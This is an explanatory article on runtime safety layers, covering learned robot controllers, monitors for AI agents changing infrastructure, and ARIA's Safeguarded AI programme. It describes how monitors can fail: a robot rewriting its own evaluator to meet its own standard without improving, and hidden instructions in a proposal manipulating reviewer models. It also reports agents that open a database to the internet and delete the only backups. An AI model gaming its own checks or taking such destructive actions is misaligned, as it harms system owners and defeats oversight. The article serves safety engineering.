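The policy trained only under the filter performed excellently as long as the filter was active, but did worse than the unprotected policy once it was removed. A likely reason is that the filter always corrected the policy's command in time during training, so steering at an obstacle never led to a collision. The unprotected policy had experienced collisions and lost reward for them.

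The penalty restores that lesson. For the car, the term that Yang and colleagues add to the reward is

min(ḣ + αh, 0) + exp(−(u_p − u)²/σ²) − 1,

where u_p is the proposed acceleration, u is what the filter sends, and ḣ is the rate at which h would change under the proposed action. The first part grows with the violation of the barrier condition. The rest grows with the size of the correction but never costs more than 1. Take the car 1 m from the wall at 1 m/s, with α = 1 and σ = 0.5, where the filter allows at most −0.5 m/s². Proposing full acceleration costs about 4 points, proposing −0.4 m/s² costs about 0.24, and proposing −0.5 costs nothing.

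Yang and colleagues then ran policies trained with both on a humanoid robot without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when told to walk into them, and climbed steps 30 cm high. They argue that noisy sensors and limited computing power make a filter hard to run on such a robot. But without a filter the robot has no runtime guarantee, and a 92.7% success rate in the simple navigation task means that about one run in 14 failed.

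A policy's reliance on the filter matters even if the filter is meant to stay on, because filters can fail. If the filter is not working in one run in a thousand, these outages cause about six failures in 10,000 runs with the policy trained only under the filter, and fewer than one with the penalised policy.

Some designs encourage a policy to adapt to its filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to cooperate with a filter by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides, and it describes using the same filter in deployment as critical. Engineers who later install a different filter, even a safer one, should therefore retest the policy's performance.

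### When retraining reopens the safety proof

The proofs described earlier hold for any primary controller, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without redoing the proofs, as long as the monitor, the backup controller and the assumptions stay the same.

Runtime assurance has a large advantage over verifying the learned controller itself, because the controller can change without being verified again. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) warns that retraining a controller to fix one failure changes its behaviour everywhere and may create new failures. It instead changes the controller's action only in selected regions of states and then verifies the controller again. The repaired controller needs no runtime layer, but every new version has to be verified.

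Retraining does require rechecking the safety proof when the monitor uses the learned model's output. Suppose the car's neural network also estimates the distance to the wall, and the monitor uses that estimate. Engineers have shown that the estimate is at most 0.3 m too high, so at 4 m/s the monitor brakes at a reading of 8.3 m. A new version of the network drives better but sometimes overestimates the distance by 1 m. When it does, the car is only 7.3 m away when the monitor brakes, and it hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s.

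It is riskier still for the planner and the monitor to share a learned *world model*, which predicts the results of actions. *Towards Safe World Models* explains that a planner searching for the best predicted outcome tends to find actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would all leave the same distance to the wall, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. On average, the plan that looks best will appear to leave about 1.6 m more distance than it really does, and a monitor that uses the same predictions will approve it.

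Retraining can also undermine a statistical guarantee, because the new policy may take the machine to places unlike those used to calibrate the monitor, as with the taxiing aircraft. If the filter is a neural network, its approximation error needs its own bound. *FAITH* (2026) proves a result for an ideal filter but states that this result doesn't guarantee the safety of the learned filter the machine uses.

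*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents a way to use a large model without trusting its perception. The large model processes camera images and instructions and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network then chooses the action using this list and readings from simple sensors, such as 11 laser distances. The small network has only two layers of 32 units, so a verification program can search for sensor readings at which it acts safely for every possible list from the large model. At those readings, a misread image can't cause an unsafe action. At other readings, a shield checks each action.

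This certificate stays valid if engineers retrain only the large model, but not if they retrain the small network. It is also statistical. The verification program works by sampling, so it may wrongly certify a small share of the inputs. In the simulated tests, no robot broke a safety rule. The approach suits rules that simple sensors can check, such as not hitting anything. It doesn't suit a rule against handing over the wrong medicine, because a distance sensor can't detect that mistake.

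The separation also disappears if a learning system can rewrite its own monitor. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) study robots that improve their own methods of improvement, including the step that decides which changes to keep. If that step judged changes to itself, the robot could learn to meet its own standard without getting better. They therefore require a separate evaluator that the robot can't read, train on or modify.

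### What an AI agent would need

AI agents built on language models carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and writing to people. A safety layer could sit between such an agent and the outside world, but the method has four requirements that are easy to meet for a car approaching a wall and harder to meet for an AI agent.

The first is *a defined state*. Software can read much of a cloud service's state exactly, including which machines are running and which addresses may connect to them. Other programs may change that state during the monitor's check, so an approval should apply only to the version that was checked. The state of a conversation includes the other person's beliefs and intentions, which logs do not contain.

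The monitor also needs *a model of consequences*. It can often find out what a configuration change would do by trying it on a copy of the system. It can't predict when an intruder would find an exposed database, but it can assume the worst case, as with wind or weak brakes, and treat the database as compromised as soon as it is exposed.

The method also needs *a written safety rule*. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to fix a database connection and opens the database to the entire internet. The command is valid and the agent has permission to give it, so ordinary checks let it through. A rule against public databases would have stopped it, but someone would have had to think of that rule in advance. A broader rule, such as "respond in proportion to the fault", covers more cases, but a simple program can't check it.

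Finally, the layer needs *a safe action to fall back on*. Doing nothing is often safe for a software agent before it starts a task, but not always halfway through. For example, an agent that stops while moving customer records may leave both the old and the new database incomplete.

### A change that the layer can undo

A change to computer infrastructure can meet all four requirements. Suppose four web servers may each open up to 100 connections to a database, and requests are timing out. The database can handle 1,000 connections, so one safety rule is that the servers' limits must not add up to more than 1,000. The other is that only these four servers may reach the database.

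1. The agent proposes a limit of 300 connections per server. The monitor calculates a total of 1,200 and rejects the change.
2. The agent proposes opening the database to every address. This breaks the second rule, so the monitor rejects it too.
3. The agent proposes 200 connections per server. The total is 800, which passes.
4. The layer saves the old settings, checks on a copy that it can restore them, and starts a 60-second timer on the machines it is about to change.
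5. The layer applies the change. If the monitor confirms within 60 seconds that the service is healthy, it cancels the timer. Otherwise the machines restore the old settings.

The saved settings do the same job as the stored braking sequence in Black-Box Simplex. They work even if the agent crashes or the change cuts off the monitor's connection, because restoring them needs no further command.

Rollback only restores settings. If the database had been open to the internet for 60 seconds, an intruder could have copied the data, and closing the connection would not undo that. The monitor therefore has to enforce the second rule before the change.

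He and Yu describe an error that no rollback can repair. An agent that needs to free disk space finds a folder of backups labelled "active". It assumes the backups are still being prepared and deletes them, but they are the only current restore points. A layer could prevent this by requiring that a tested restore point exist after every action. As in the car example, there is a safe set, here the states with a tested restore point, and the deletion would take the system out of it.

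He and Yu use a panel of language models from different families to make judgements that fixed rules can't capture. The models have roles such as security auditor and database administrator. The agent must state which resources it will change, how, and what must remain true afterwards. The panel's threshold for approval rises with the possible damage, including how hard the change would be to reverse. Some members have a veto. In tests based on 500 scenarios, leaving out ambiguous ones, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. Review typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds.

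This is a large improvement but not a proof of safety. If the panel's errors were independent, an agent that submitted 100 unsafe changes would have a 26% chance of getting at least one approved. He and Yu also warn that similar models tend to make the same mistakes and that instructions hidden in a proposal could manipulate the reviewers. A panel is therefore best used alongside fixed rules.

### Advice that nobody can take back

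A user might tell a chatbot that a new medicine makes them dizzy and ask whether to stop taking it. The relevant state includes the dose, their other medicines, their medical history and whether they will follow the answer, but little of this is in the message. There is also no adequate model of the consequences, since the same answer might lead one user to call a doctor and another to throw the pills away.

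A runtime assurance layer can't check text against a rule such as "do no harm". It can check a narrower rule such as "never advise anyone to stop a prescribed medicine", but that rule would block the right answer for someone having a severe allergic reaction to their medicine. Refusing to answer, which seems the natural fallback, could delay help that person urgently needs. The layer also can't withdraw advice once someone has read it.

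Two people can send the same message and need opposite answers. No monitor that receives only the message can be reliably right about both, because of the limit on partial observation described earlier. Asking whether the person has trouble breathing could help tell them apart. A layer could also enforce a narrower rule, such as never stating a dose above the published maximum. This would guarantee that the text follows the rule, but not that the reader is safe.

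### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, has committed £59 million to extending mathematical guarantees to systems that use advanced AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original three-part plan. It centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. This gatekeeper is unrelated to the planning algorithm of the same name.

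1. AI systems help experts write a mathematical model of the surroundings and a specification of what counts as safe, both in a form that people can audit.
2. AI systems search for a proof that a controller keeps the probability of harm below a set limit, and a small, verified program checks the proof.
3. A training process turns a powerful general model into a controller that is easier to verify.

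Such a proof is hard to find but comparatively easy to check, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. A specification might limit the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

The plan also included a backup controller that performs the task less well but meets the specification in a wider range of situations. The system switches to it if it can't verify that the high-performance controller is safe. Dalrymple suggested running a fast verifier during operation and comparing sensor data with the model to detect when they diverge.

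In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to give a single organisation £18 million to develop the programme's machine-learning parts. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had advanced faster than expected, so many of the capabilities this organisation would have developed would probably arrive soon anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

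ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. The agency is now spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure. In the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. A main controller, monitor and backup controller with a joint certificate remain one possible design for later work on physical systems.

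None of these reasons implies that the gatekeeper design failed. But with this change, the programme postponed the large physical demonstration that would have tested it.

### Can anyone write adequate models and specifications?

Dalrymple raises the main objection to the plan, that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world, and replies that a gatekeeper only needs a model of one task. Dalrymple looks for applications that scientists already understand in principle, that are not too sensitive to small changes, and that have working controllers to compare against, such as balancing an electricity grid. Where knowledge is incomplete, the model can contain ranges or probabilities instead of exact values.

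Supporters can also cite an earlier programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Verifying large systems has taken too much human work, but AI could change that. Supporters add that testing has a worse problem than verification, because a finite set of tests gives little evidence about situations outside it.

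The strongest counterargument is that a proof only moves the problem into the specification. Ammann acknowledges that the more machines can prove, the more everything depends on the specification and its assumptions. AI can write a model much faster than people can audit it, and an omission is harder to notice than an error. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that a learned model may contain everything needed for a task and still lack the fact that separates a safe action from a dangerous one.

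Critics can also argue that the plan's criteria exclude the hardest uses of general AI, such as giving advice, negotiating and managing organisations. People want AI to do these things, but scientists have no agreed model of them, and the people affected disagree about what counts as harm. Ammann's plan funds separate research on how groups that disagree could choose acceptable risks together. ARIA also lists as an open question how far its approach depends on the reliability of the AI systems that write the models.

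The supporters have the better case for grids and software, where experts can specify most of the rules and measure most of the system's state. The critics are more convincing about advice to people, where faster proofs would not help because the model and the rule are missing. ARIA's move to cybersecurity will test whether AI can make proofs practical for large systems, but it will provide much less evidence on whether anyone can write an adequate model of how people behave.
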